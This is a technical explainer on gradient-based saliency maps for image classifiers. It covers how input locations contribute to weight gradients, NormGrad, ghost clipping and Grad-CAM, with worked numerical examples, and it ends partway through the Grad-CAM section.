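# Gradient-based saliency maps and the contributions of input locations to weight gradients

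## Saliency maps, input gradients and weight gradients

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each part of an input, meant to show how much that part matters to a neural network's behaviour on that input. For a photograph the scores form a heat map that one can lay over the picture, and for a sentence they shade the words. Saliency maps are among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers, according to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026). (In vision research the same term also names maps of where people's eyes go first, which is a different subject.)

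Many saliency maps are computed from gradients. A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes as others change. Neural networks learn using gradients, so the software for computing them is always available. But training uses the gradient for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, while a saliency map describes the input image. Understanding how the two are related requires some knowledge of what happens inside a classifier.

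### Filters, channels and locations

A classifier receives a colour picture as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. Researchers first developed these maps for convolutional networks, in which most layers consist of small blocks of weights called filters. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels of a colour picture has 27 weights, nine per colour. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the 27 values beneath them and adds up the products. Repeating this across the picture gives a new grid of numbers.

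A layer has many filters, and each produces its own grid, called a channel. The stack of channels is the layer's feature map. A position in the grid is a location, written u, and the values of all the channels at that location form the activation x_u. With 64 filters, x_u is a vector of 64 numbers. Later layers apply filters to feature maps instead of pixels. The grid usually shrinks from layer to layer while the number of channels grows. ResNet-18, a common network, turns a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 512 channels on a 7-by-7 grid, so a location near the end of the network corresponds to a broad patch of the picture.

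A convolutional network applies the same filters at every location. A network without this sharing has to learn from scratch that nearby pixels are related, as Princeton University's lecture notes *Convolutional Nets* explain, and it has to relearn what an object looks like for each place the object might appear. In a small demonstration from Birchfield's (2026) *Introduction to Computer Vision*, an AI-written textbook with runnable code, two networks learned to tell plus signs from circles near the centre of an image and were then tested on the same shapes near the corners. The network without shared filters got 73.3% right and the convolutional one got 100%, though sharing explains only part of the difference because the convolutional network also discarded position before its final layer. Convolutional networks remain central to computer vision alongside the newer vision transformers,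 according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks*.

### The class score and the loss

The last layer produces one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If a picture of a cat beside a dog scores 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and −2 for "truck", the probabilities are about 73%, 27% and 0.2%.

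Training also requires a loss, a number that measures how badly these probabilities fit the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the label is "cat", the loss here is about 0.32, and it approaches zero as the probability of "cat" approaches 100%.

Differentiating the loss gives a different result from differentiating a class score. The derivative of the loss with respect to each class score is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. In the example, this is −0.27 for "cat", +0.27 for "dog" and almost zero for "truck". The gradient of the loss therefore gives about equal weight to evidence for the cat and evidence against the dog, whereas the gradient of the cat score does not include the dog score. The loss gradient also shrinks toward zero when the network is correct and confident, because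 all these derivatives do, but the gradient of the score need not.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw class score to the probability for a related reason. They were generating images to maximise the network's output for a class, and an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less distinct.

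### One backward pass, two gradients

The forward pass computes the scores from the picture, layer by layer. The software keeps every layer's activations in memory for the backward pass, or backpropagation, which applies the chain rule in the opposite direction. The backward pass starts at either the loss or a class score and computes how that output would change with each layer's activations. At location u, the result is the backpropagated gradient g_u, a vector with one entry per channel, like x_u.

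At each layer, the software combines the arriving gradient with the layer's weights to get the gradient for the layer's input activations, and with those activations to get the gradient for the weights. Training doesn't adjust the pixels, so it doesn't need their gradient, and lecture slides from Georgia Tech describe the backward pass as stopping at the input layer for that reason. Producing a saliency map over the pixels requires carrying the calculation one layer further.

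The two results describe different experiments:

- The **input gradient** is the derivative of a class score or loss with respect to the input values, with the weights held fixed. It describes how the output would change if a pixel changed.
- The **weight gradient** is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, with the picture held fixed. A training step subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights, so it describes how learning from this picture would change the network.

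Simonyan and colleagues drew the same contrast when they described how they generated images. Training adjusts the weights, but they kept the weights fixed and adjusted the image.

A toy classifier with three pixels and no hidden layers shows how much the two gradients can differ. Its score is the sum of each pixel value times its weight, and a positive score favours the class. The pixel values are 0.1, 3 and 5, and their weights are 2, −0.5 and 0, so the score is −1.3. With two classes, this score gives the class a probability of 21%. Suppose the picture does belong to the class, so the classifier is wrong.

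| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.1 | 3 | 5 |
| Weight | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Input gradient of the score | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Change in score if the pixel is set to zero | −0.2 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Weight gradient of the loss | −0.08 | −2.36 | −3.93 |

For a classifier this simple, the input gradient is the list of weights, and it highlights pixel A. Pixel C has no influence on the score, yet it has the largest weight gradient, because the weight gradient here is the prediction error (0.21 − 1, or −0.79) times the pixel's value, and C is the brightest pixel. A training step that subtracts a tenth of the weight gradient moves C's weight from 0 to 0.39 and raises the score from −1.3 to about 1.4. Pixel C then contributes more to the score than the other two pixels together, which the input gradient could not show because it describes the network before the step.

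In practice, Birchfield notes, training usually averages the gradient over a small random batch, such as 32 or 256 examples. Popular optimisers such as Adam also rescale the step for each weight separately. The weight gradient from one picture is therefore only that picture's influence on the update, and the weights may well move in a different direction.

A weight gradient is also harder to turn into a picture than an input gradient. The input gradient of a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 entries, three per pixel, so one can draw it almost directly. The weight gradient of ResNet-18 has 11,689,512 entries, one per weight, and none of them corresponds to a location in the image. A map is still possible because the network applies the same filter at many locations, and the filter's gradient is a sum with one term for each location.

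### From 2013 to the weight-gradient reading

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues ranked the pixels of an image by the size of the class score's gradient, which takes a single backward pass. They credited a similar technique to a 2010 paper on Bayesian classification. Deconvolutional networks appeared at about the same time. Later methods include guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation, Excitation Backprop, DeepLIFT, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, CAM and Grad-CAM, as well as many descendants that *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts into families. Speed is a large part of the appeal, according to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), since a few backward passes are enough for a heat map. All these methods aim to explain a network's output. *NormGrad*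 (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2019) instead looks for the image locations that contribute to the model's training, using the sum that makes up a weight gradient. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) proposed that several existing maps, including the 2013 gradient map, already measure how much each pixel contributes to changing the weights in a training step.

In 2019 the group presented explaining an output and finding what matters for training as separate aims. The two give different results in the toy classifier, where pixel A scores highest in the 2013 map but pixel C contributes most to the real weight gradient. The 2020 paper takes the bolder position of bringing the aims together by counting more weights, including those of imagined layers that leave the network's output unchanged. Whether this is a discovery about the old maps or mostly a convenient way of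 writing them down depends on the algebra and on whether the maps behave as we would expect from this interpretation.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input were more relevant than others to the model's decision. They distinguish two standards for judging it. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, say that a faithful saliency map should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

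The two standards can conflict. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map of that classifier marks the snow, while a map that marks the animal would persuade more people but hide the fault. Agreement with an object's outline is therefore an uncertain guide to faithfulness. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a map can fall on the object and be unfaithful, or fall elsewhere and be faithful if the model uses the surroundings.

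Asking people which map looks right does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Even a map that improves people's decisions may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is unlikely to be achieved, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

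Measurements also show that a saliency map can look right without being faithful to the model. Poolpol and colleagues applied seven saliency methods to a classifier of breast MRI scans. In their example of a malignant case, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion. The team then hid parts of the scans from the model, starting with those each map ranked highest, and tracked the model's confidence. A lower average confidence means a better ranking. The average was 0.34 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for HiResCAM, a related method designed to be more faithful, compared with 0.51 for a random order. The classifier was right only 57% of the time. The researchers respond that a faithful map has to reflect the model, whether the model is good or bad. This is true by definition, but they leave open whether the same methods would perform best on a stronger model.

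Wang and colleagues observe that importance has no rigorous mathematical definition and that one prediction cannot by itself determine a score for every pixel. The toy classifier has the same problem with only three pixels. Pixel A matters most if one changes the values slightly, pixel B if one sets them to zero, and pixel C if one trains on the picture. A map can be accurate for any one of these measures and still mislead a reader who had another in mind. In particular, a map based on weight gradients shows what a network would learn from an image, which may differ from what it relies on now.

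Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so tests of faithfulness rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the results of these tests can vary between tasks and models. Researchers have proved theorems about gradient maps and compared the maps with objects that people had marked. They have also changed the class, the weights or the image to see whether the maps changed accordingly, and removed evidence from the input or added it. Researchers can test the claim about weight gradients more directly, by taking the training step and measuring its effect.

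## How each place in the input contributes to a weight gradient

The toy classifier had a separate weight for each of its three pixels, so each entry of its weight gradient corresponded to one pixel. A convolutional layer shares its weights across locations, so the gradient of a single weight combines effects from the whole grid. The chain rule separates these effects by location.

### One term per location

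When a layer applies the same weights at every location, the gradient of each weight is a sum with one term per location. Here x_u is the activation that enters the layer at location u, and g_u is the derivative of the loss or class score with respect to the layer's output there. A small change in one weight alters the output at every location, and each alteration changes the loss or score by an amount that depends on g_u. For very small changes, these effects add up. The form of each term depends on how the layer uses its weights.

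A bias layer adds b_k to channel k at every location. Raising b_k raises the channel by the same amount everywhere, so each location u contributes g_u. A scaling layer multiplies channel k by α_k. Raising α_k changes the channel in proportion to the input value at each location, so each location u contributes g_u times x_u, channel by channel. Rebuffi and colleagues include these two layers because modern networks use them in batch normalisation, which standardises each channel and then rescales and shifts it.

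A 1×1 convolution computes each output channel as a weighted sum of the input channels at the same location. The weight w_qp multiplies input channel p on its way to output channel q, so location u adds entry q of g_u times entry p of x_u to that weight's gradient. The products for all q and p form a matrix, the outer product g_u x_uᵀ, and the whole gradient is

dL/dW = Σ_u g_u x_uᵀ

where L stands for the loss or the class score.

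An N×N filter also covers neighbouring locations. Software unfolds the patch under the filter into one long vector containing all its values. The filter acts on this vector as a 1×1 filter acts on x_u, so the contribution is the outer product of g_u and the unfolded patch.

| Layer | Contribution of location u | Size with 64 channels in and out |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | g_u | 64 numbers |
| Scaling | g_u times x_u, channel by channel | 64 numbers |
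| 1×1 convolution | g_u x_uᵀ | 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers |
| 3×3 convolution | g_u times the unfolded patch, transposed | 64 × 576 = 36,864 numbers |

Grosse and Martens (2016) wrote out the sum before it was used for saliency maps, in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, while designing a faster way to train convolutional networks. They also describe how software computes it as one large matrix product, without producing the separate terms, which would take a lot of memory to store. Their running example is the second convolutional layer of AlexNet, a well-known early network, with 48 input channels, 128 filters of 5 by 5 and 729 locations. Each location's contribution has 153,600 entries, and all of them together have about 112 million for a single picture. The vectors g_u and the unfolded patches together have fewer than a million entries, and every contribution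 can be rebuilt from them.

With filters larger than 1×1, each location lies under the filter in several positions, so it is less obvious which location should get the credit. In 2020, Rebuffi and colleagues assigned the whole contribution to the location at the centre of the patch. Their 2019 method added the size of the contribution to every pixel in the patch, which gives a smoother map from the same values.

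### The size of one contribution

The usual measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For an outer product, every entry is some g_q times some x_p, so its square is g_q² times x_p². Adding these up over all q and p gives the sum of the g_q² times the sum of the x_p², and therefore

‖g_u x_uᵀ‖ = ‖g_u‖ × ‖x_u‖

One can therefore compute the size of a contribution from the norms of two vectors, even when the contribution has thousands of entries. The contribution is large only where the activation is strong and the output is sensitive to changes there.

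*Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) used the same identity to measure the size of each training example's weight gradient, partly so that influential examples could be sampled more often during training. A fully connected layer uses its weights once per example, so the example's entire gradient for that layer is a single outer product. Running backpropagation separately for each example roughly doubles the arithmetic, while computing the product of norms adds very little. A convolutional layer uses its weights at many locations per example, so its gradient is a sum of outer products, and the product of norms gives the size of each term but not of the sum.

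### An example with three locations

Suppose a feature map has three locations and two channels, and a 1×1 convolution turns it into two new channels. The backward pass starts from a class score. In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of each matrix.

| Location | x_u | g_u | g_u x_uᵀ | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | [5, 0; 0, 0] | 5 |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (3, −4) | [12, 9; −16, −12] | 25 |
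| 3 | (5, 0) | (−1, 0) | [−5, 0; 0, 0] | 5 |
| Total | | | [12, 9; −16, −12] | 25 |

Locations 1 and 3 hold the same activation. Strengthening the first output channel would raise the class score through location 1 and lower it equally through location 3. Both locations use the same weight, so their contributions to its gradient cancel, and the total gradient equals location 2's contribution.

The norm of 5 at location 1 still has an exact meaning. It is the distance by which the total gradient would move if one deleted that location's term from the sum. The same is true of location 3. Yet deleting both terms together would not move the total at all, so one cannot add up the norms of several locations to find what the group contributes. (Deleting a term is also different from covering part of the picture, which could change the activations and gradients at other locations.)

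### Cross terms

The squared norm of the total shows how the contributions combine. Every entry of the total is a sum over locations, and squaring a sum produces one term for each pair of locations u and v, including each location paired with itself. When one collects these terms over all the entries, the gradients and the activations separate into two dot products:

‖Σ_u g_u x_uᵀ‖² = Σ_u Σ_v (g_u · g_v)(x_u · x_v)

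For the three locations, the pairs are as follows.

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location 1** | 1 × 25 = 25 | 3 × 20 = 60 | −1 × 25 = −25 |
| **Location 2** | 3 × 20 = 60 | 25 × 25 = 625 | −3 × 20 = −60 |
| **Location 3** | −1 × 25 = −25 | −3 × 20 = −60 | 1 × 25 = 25 |

The diagonal holds the squared norms of the separate contributions, which add up to 675. The six cross terms add up to −50, so the total is 625, the square of 25. A map of norms uses only the diagonal.

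Contributions can also reinforce one another. If all 49 locations of a 7-by-7 grid made the same contribution, the squared norm of their sum would be 49 × 49 = 2,401 times that of one contribution. The diagonal would account for only 49/2,401 of that squared norm, or about 2%.

The rows of the table sum to 60, 625 and −60. If we take a very small step along the total gradient to raise the class score, the part of the rise that passes through each location is its row sum times the step size. The step raises the score through location 1 and lowers it through location 3, although a map of norms gives both a 5.

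How much the cross terms matter in real networks depends partly on the architecture. Grosse and Martens's method assumes that gradients at different locations are uncorrelated. They tested this by training small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on pictures of house numbers. The gradients at different locations were only very weakly correlated, apart from modest correlations in the last convolutional layer of the CIFAR-10 network, while the activations were strongly correlated. They suspected that the gradient correlations were weak because of max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood and therefore passes gradient back to just one location in it. When they replaced it with average pooling, the gradient correlations became much stronger.

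This suggests that in networks with max-pooling, positive and negative cross terms roughly cancel over many pictures, so the diagonal approximates the total fairly well on average. It may still be far from the total for a single picture, as in the three-location example.

A ResNet, by contrast, averages its final feature map over all locations, and Rebuffi and colleagues point out that every location then receives the same gradient. The activations there are never negative, because the preceding ReLU replaces negative values with zero. For a 1×1 filter placed just before the averaging, all the cross terms are therefore zero or positive, so the diagonal never exceeds the total.

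### Ghost clipping

Differentially private training requires the exact norm of each example's total gradient, including the cross terms. It shrinks any example's gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit and then adds random noise, so that no single example can affect the model much. Storing a full gradient for each example to compute these norms can exhaust the memory.

In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021), Li, Tramèr and colleagues solved this for text, where a layer applies the same weights to each token (a word or part of a word). They calculate one table of dot products between the activations of all pairs of tokens and another for the gradients. They then multiply the tables entry by entry and add up the results to get the squared norm. They call the method ghost clipping because they never form the example's gradient in memory. With a single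 token, the formula reduces to Goodfellow's product.

The memory saving can be large. GPT-2's embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, has about 38 million weights, while the two tables for a text of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model accepts, have a total of about 2.1 million entries. In tests with sequences of 100 tokens, ghost clipping used about a third of the memory of Opacus, a software library that stores each example's gradient.

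*Scalable & Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Mao and Xu, 2022) extended the method to images by using unfolded patches as the activations. The number of entries in the tables is twice the square of the number of locations, so the tables save memory only when this is less than the number of weights in the layer. For a 224-by-224-pixel picture, the first layer of VGG16 has 50,176 locations, so the tables would need about 5 billion entries to find the norm of a gradient with 1,728. The last convolutional layer has 196 locations, so the tables need 76,832 entries, while the gradient has 2.4 million. Bu and colleagues found that ghost clipping alone could not fit even one ImageNet picture into memory on VGG networks, so their software chooses the method that uses less memory for each layer.

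In deep layers, the cross terms take little enough compute to include in a saliency map, since a 7-by-7 grid has only 2,401 pairs of locations. Leaving out the cross terms does simplify the map's definition, because each location's score then depends only on its own two vectors.

The squared norms of different layers normally add up without any cross terms, because each layer has its own weights. GPT-2 is an exception, since it uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score possible next tokens. El Mais, Chehab and colleagues (2026), in *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*, show that adding the squared norms from the two uses gives the wrong answer, because it leaves out a term equal to twice the dot product of the two gradients. They know of no way to compute that dot product without forming the gradients in full, and they recommend giving the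 two uses separate matrices. But the pair formula seems to offer a way, because both gradients are sums of outer products over tokens, so their dot product is again a sum over pairs of tokens.

### Two examples and a whole training run

The same algebra works when the two sums come from different examples. The dot product of their gradients is

Σ_u Σ_v (g_u · g'_v)(x_u · x'_v)

where u runs over the locations of the first example and v over those of the second. A positive result means that a small training step on one example lowers the loss on the other. Two locations in different pictures affect each other only if both their activations and their gradients have something in common. If the activations are similar but the gradients point in opposite directions, learning from one picture undoes part of what the network would learn from the other.

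*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses this "ghost dot-product" to estimate the value of training examples, and obtains the dot products between all pairs in a batch from one backward pass. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) describes the two factors as an error correlation and an activation correlation. As with ghost clipping, the advantage shrinks as inputs get longer, and *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) notes that forming the gradients explicitly eventually becomes more efficient. According to *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), earlier work dismissed the direct method too quickly, because the ghost method's computation also grows with the number of examples one compares against.

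Training repeats such updates many times. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write a trained linear layer as its initial weights plus all the contributions it has ever received:

W = W_0 + Σ_t e_t x_tᵀ

Here x_t is an input that the layer received during training, and e_t is the gradient at the layer's output multiplied by minus the learning rate. For a convolutional layer, t runs over every location of every training picture. The underlying mathematics goes back to the 1960s, as Irie and colleagues acknowledge. If the layer now receives a new input x, its output is

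W_0 x + Σ_t e_t (x_t · x)

Each past contribution affects the new output in proportion to the similarity between the old input and the new input, x. If x is at right angles to every training input, training does not change the layer's response to it.

For example, suppose a step of size 0.01 along the total gradient has raised the class score, and the layer then receives the input (3, −4). This input is at right angles to the activation at location 2, so that location's contribution, the largest of the three, has no effect. The input is not at right angles to the activations at locations 1 and 3, but their contributions cancel as before, so the output does not change. For the input (1, 0), the output changes by (0.12, −0.16), and all of this change comes from location 2.

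Irie and colleagues tested this view on a small network that recognised handwritten digits. They recorded all 384,000 inputs that each layer received during training. For each test image, they then summed the similarities x_t · x within each class of training examples. When the network classified the image correctly, the correct class had the highest sum in 75% of cases at the first layer and 85% at the last. When the network was wrong, the class it chose had the highest sum in 50% to 60% of cases.

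They also tried weighting each similarity by the norm of e_t and found no consistent trend. They presume this is because the norm discards the signs of the error's components. They give no figures for this, and they were comparing training examples, not locations. The result is still a reason for caution about saliency maps based on norms, which discard the same signs.

In another experiment, the team trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%, although the sum still included all the contributions from the digits. The later contributions from clothing also responded to digits and interfered. In one case the network classified a clear 1 as a 3, and the training examples that matched it most strongly in the last layer were dresses, which were labeled 3 in the clothing set.

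The formula is exact for plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so the terms are no longer outer products. The method also requires recording the inputs and errors during training, so it does not work on an already trained model.

### Starting from the loss or the class score

The gradient g_u depends on what the backward pass starts from, but the activation x_u doesn't, because it comes from the forward pass. In the earlier picture of a cat beside a dog, starting from the loss makes g_u at each location about −0.27 times the gradient of the cat score plus 0.27 times the gradient of the dog score. A patch showing the dog can therefore contribute strongly to the weight gradient of the loss even if it hardly affects the cat score.

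The loss gradient can shrink severely on confidently classified pictures. If the cat score were 10 instead of 4, both factors of 0.27 would fall to about 0.0009, roughly a 300-fold drop. In a two-class network with a single score, like the toy classifier, the loss multiplies every g_u by the same number. At 99% confidence in the correct class, the norms in the three-location example would be 0.05, 0.25 and 0.05 instead of 5, 25 and 5. Their relative sizes would stay the same, so a heat map rescaled to its own maximum would look the same. With more classes, the relative sizes can also change, because the loss combines several different gradients.

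The shrinking is appropriate if the map is meant to show how a picture would change the weights, since a picture that the network already classifies well would hardly change them. But the small contributions don't explain much about why the network is confident. Rebuffi and colleagues include the loss in their definition of g_u, which fits their interest in training. Most methods in the Grad-CAM family start from the class score, according to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025).

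One can also start from the probability of the class. The same paper proves that, before Grad-CAM discards negative values, its map for the probability of class c is

p_c Σ_k p_k (E_c − E_k)

where p_k is the probability of class k, E_k is the map for its score, and the sum covers all the other classes. For the cat, this comes to about 0.2 times the difference between the cat map and the dog map. It approaches zero when the network is nearly certain of the class and also when the network gives the class almost no chance. In the second case the loss gradient is at its strongest.

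*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally recommends probabilities, except for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish. It suggests the logarithm of the probability as a third option. This is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, and norms ignore sign, so a map of norms would be the same for either. Rebuffi and colleagues noted in 2019 that, for the same reason, the norms are the same whether the network is being trained on a picture or made worse on it.

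One advantage of using the loss instead of a class score is that adding the same quantity to every class score doesn't change the resulting map. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the class scores add up to zero, so the added quantity cancels. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates that the same addition can badly distort maps based on a class score, even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

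### What a location means in a deep layer

These formulas all assign contributions to positions in a layer's grid. To draw the contributions over the image, software enlarges the grid to the image's size, which treats each position as representing the pixels beneath it. This is reasonable in early layers, where an activation depends on only a few pixels, but less so in later layers.

The region of the picture that can influence an activation is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network in which each layer feeds only the next:

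r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) × (the product of the strides of all layers before l)

Here k_l is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer l, and the stride is the number of positions it moves at a time. For the last convolutional layer of VGG16, this gives a receptive field 196 pixels wide. A receptive field that lies fully inside a 224-pixel-wide picture covers about three quarters of the picture's area. Neighbouring locations are 16 pixels apart, so their receptive fields overlap almost completely. For ResNet-50, the paper's software library, *receptive field*, lists a width of 483 pixels. That is more than twice the width of the picture, so every location in the final 7-by-7 grid can depend on every pixel.

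Position is still informative in these layers, because the pixels in a receptive field do not all have equal influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence is strongest at the centre and falls off in a bell curve, so the effective receptive field is only a fraction of the theoretical one. A bright spot on a map from a deep layer therefore reflects the pixels beneath it more than others, but pixels elsewhere in the image may also have contributed.

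Even in the first layer, the gradient g_u can depend on distant pixels, because it passes back through all the later layers, whose activations depend on the rest of the picture. Changing a pixel in one corner can therefore change the contribution of a location in the opposite corner without changing the activation there. To measure each pixel's full effect on the weight gradient, one would have to differentiate that gradient with respect to the pixels.

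## How extraction and aggregation turn contributions into a map

A heat map needs one number per location, but a location's contribution to a weight gradient is a vector or a matrix. Rebuffi and colleagues compute this number in two steps. Extraction isolates each location's contribution at a chosen layer. Aggregation turns that contribution into a single number, for example by adding up its entries or taking its norm. Both steps use only the activations from one forward pass and the gradients from one backward pass.

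The procedure covers methods that leave backpropagation unchanged. Researchers had proposed several of these for different reasons, but Rebuffi and colleagues argue that they differ only in the layer from which they extract contributions and the rule they use to aggregate them.

### The virtual identity layer

Most existing maps combine activations and gradients from the same point in the network, such as the output of a ReLU. The weight gradient of a real layer instead combines the activations that enter the layer with the gradients at its output. The two can have different numbers of channels, in which case one cannot multiply x_u and g_u channel by channel. For example, some 1×1 convolutions in ResNet-50 turn 256 channels into 64. Other points in the network, including the output of a ReLU, have no weights.

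Rebuffi and colleagues get around this by imagining an extra layer at the chosen point, with weights that leave its input unchanged. This virtual identity layer can be a bias layer with all biases 0, a scaling layer with all multipliers 1, or a 1×1 convolution whose weights form the identity matrix. For a larger filter, the weight at the centre of the matching channel is 1 and all the others are 0. The layer doesn't have to be added to the actual network, since it wouldn't change the output. Its weights still have gradients, because changing a multiplier from 1 to 1.01 would change the class score. The contributions to these gradients show how training on the picture would begin to change the layer if it existed.

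Suppose we put an imagined bias layer in front of the three-pixel toy classifier, with a single bias that all three pixels share. Raising the bias brightens every pixel equally, so the pixels' contributions to its gradient (2, −0.5 and 0) are the same as the input gradient. With a scaling layer, the contributions are the pixel values times the input gradient (0.2, −1.5 and 0). Pixel C contributes nothing in either case, although it contributes the most to the gradient of the classifier's real weights. The 2013 gradient map therefore measures contributions to the gradient of a weight that the classifier doesn't have.

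Rebuffi and colleagues tested how much difference the imagined layer makes by computing NormGrad maps for 50,000 ImageNet pictures in two ways, once using the activations entering a real convolutional layer and once using an imagined 1×1 convolution placed just after it. They did this at four 1×1 layers of ResNet-50 and five 3×3 layers of VGG16. The average rank correlation between the two versions ranged from 94.33% at the last convolutional layer of VGG16 to 99.48% at an early layer of ResNet-50. In the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest point of a map falls on the object, the two versions differed by an average of 0.53 percentage points.

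High correlations are partly expected, because both versions multiply the norm of the activations by the same gradient norm at each location, so the maps would agree to some extent even if the activations before and after the layer had little in common. The comparison covered only convolutional layers and only NormGrad. It supports using an imagined convolution in place of a real one, but it did not test the imagined bias and scaling layers behind the older maps.

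### Four maps as pairs of choices

The three-location example had activations of (5, 0), (4, 3) and (5, 0), and gradients of (1, 0), (3, −4) and (−1, 0). Suppose these activations and gradients come from the same point in a network, and the backward pass starts from a class score. The table shows each method's scores for locations 1, 2 and 3. Here g_k and x_k are the gradient and activation of channel k at one location, and the positive part of a number is the number itself, or zero if the number is negative.

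| Map | Imagined layer | Aggregation | Formula | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Bias | Largest absolute value | max_k \|g_k\| | 1, 4, 1 |
| Linear approximation | Scaling | Sum | Σ_k g_k x_k | 5, 0, −5 |
| Selective NormGrad | Scaling | Positive part, then norm | ‖(g_k x_k)₊‖ | 5, 12, 0 |
| NormGrad | 1×1 convolution | Norm | ‖g_u‖ × ‖x_u‖ | 5, 25, 5 |

The **gradient map** shows how strongly the class score responds to a small change in the most influential channel at each location. For a colour picture, this is the largest of the absolute gradients for red, green and blue. The formula doesn't use the activations, so a location can have a high value even if the filters detected almost nothing there. It also drops the gradient's sign, so location 2 gets its 4 from the second channel even though a stronger activation there would lower the class score.

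**Linear approximation** shows how the score would change if all the activations at one location grew by the same percentage. A 1% increase at location 1 would raise the score by about 0.05, and a 1% increase at location 3 would lower it by about 0.05. At location 2, the two channels' contributions of 12 and −12 cancel. Rebuffi and colleagues compare the sum to a vote among the channels.

They also state that this map highlights the locations that the channel updates would affect most. This is not true in the example, where the total gradient is 12 for the first channel's multiplier (5 + 12 − 5) and −12 for the second channel's. A small step along this gradient strengthens the first channel and weakens the second, and both changes raise the score through location 2. Per unit of step size, the score rises by 288 through location 2 and by 60 through location 1, and falls by 60 through location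 3. Yet linear approximation gives zero to location 2, where the step has the largest effect. Its scores would match the effects if the step raised both multipliers equally, but a training step need not do so.

NormGrad measures how much the weight gradient of a 1×1 convolution would change if a location's contribution were removed. A location can therefore have a high value whether it raises or lowers the class score. For example, when Rebuffi and colleagues (2019) chose the class "tiger cat" for a picture of a cat and a dog, NormGrad highlighted both animals.

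**Selective NormGrad** is a later variant meant to make the map depend more on the class. It measures the strength of the favourable channels at each location, and channels that count against the class cannot cancel them. Location 2 therefore scores 12, while location 3, which has no favourable channel, scores zero. If the backward pass starts from the loss, a positive product raises the loss, so the signs must be reversed first.

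Rebuffi and colleagues wanted a rule that also works for convolutions, whose contributions are matrices. Each entry of such a matrix pairs an input channel with an output channel, and the input channels can interact differently for each output channel, so they saw no clear meaning in a sum or maximum. A norm measures the size of a contribution of any shape. One can still compute all nine combinations of the three layers and three simple rules for the example:

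| Imagined layer | Sum | Largest absolute value | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1, −1, −1 | 1, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 1 |
| Scaling | 5, 0, −5 | 5, 12, 5 | 5, 17, 5 |
| 1×1 convolution | 5, −7, −5 | 5, 16, 5 | 5, 25, 5 |

In this example, the aggregation rule matters more than the layer, because location 1 always ranks first with a sum and location 2 always ranks first with the other rules.

It can also matter a great deal in real networks. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) point out in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* that the framework doesn't discuss how filters such as the absolute value affect a map. They tested this on VGG16 by adding an absolute value to Grad-CAM before its terms were combined. The average correlation between the maps for the most likely and least likely classes rose from 0.03 to 0.69, which means the maps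 depended much less on the class.

### Where Grad-CAM fits

Grad-CAM does not generally come from such a pair of choices. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient over all locations and use this average, ḡ, to score each location:

max(0, ḡ · x_u)

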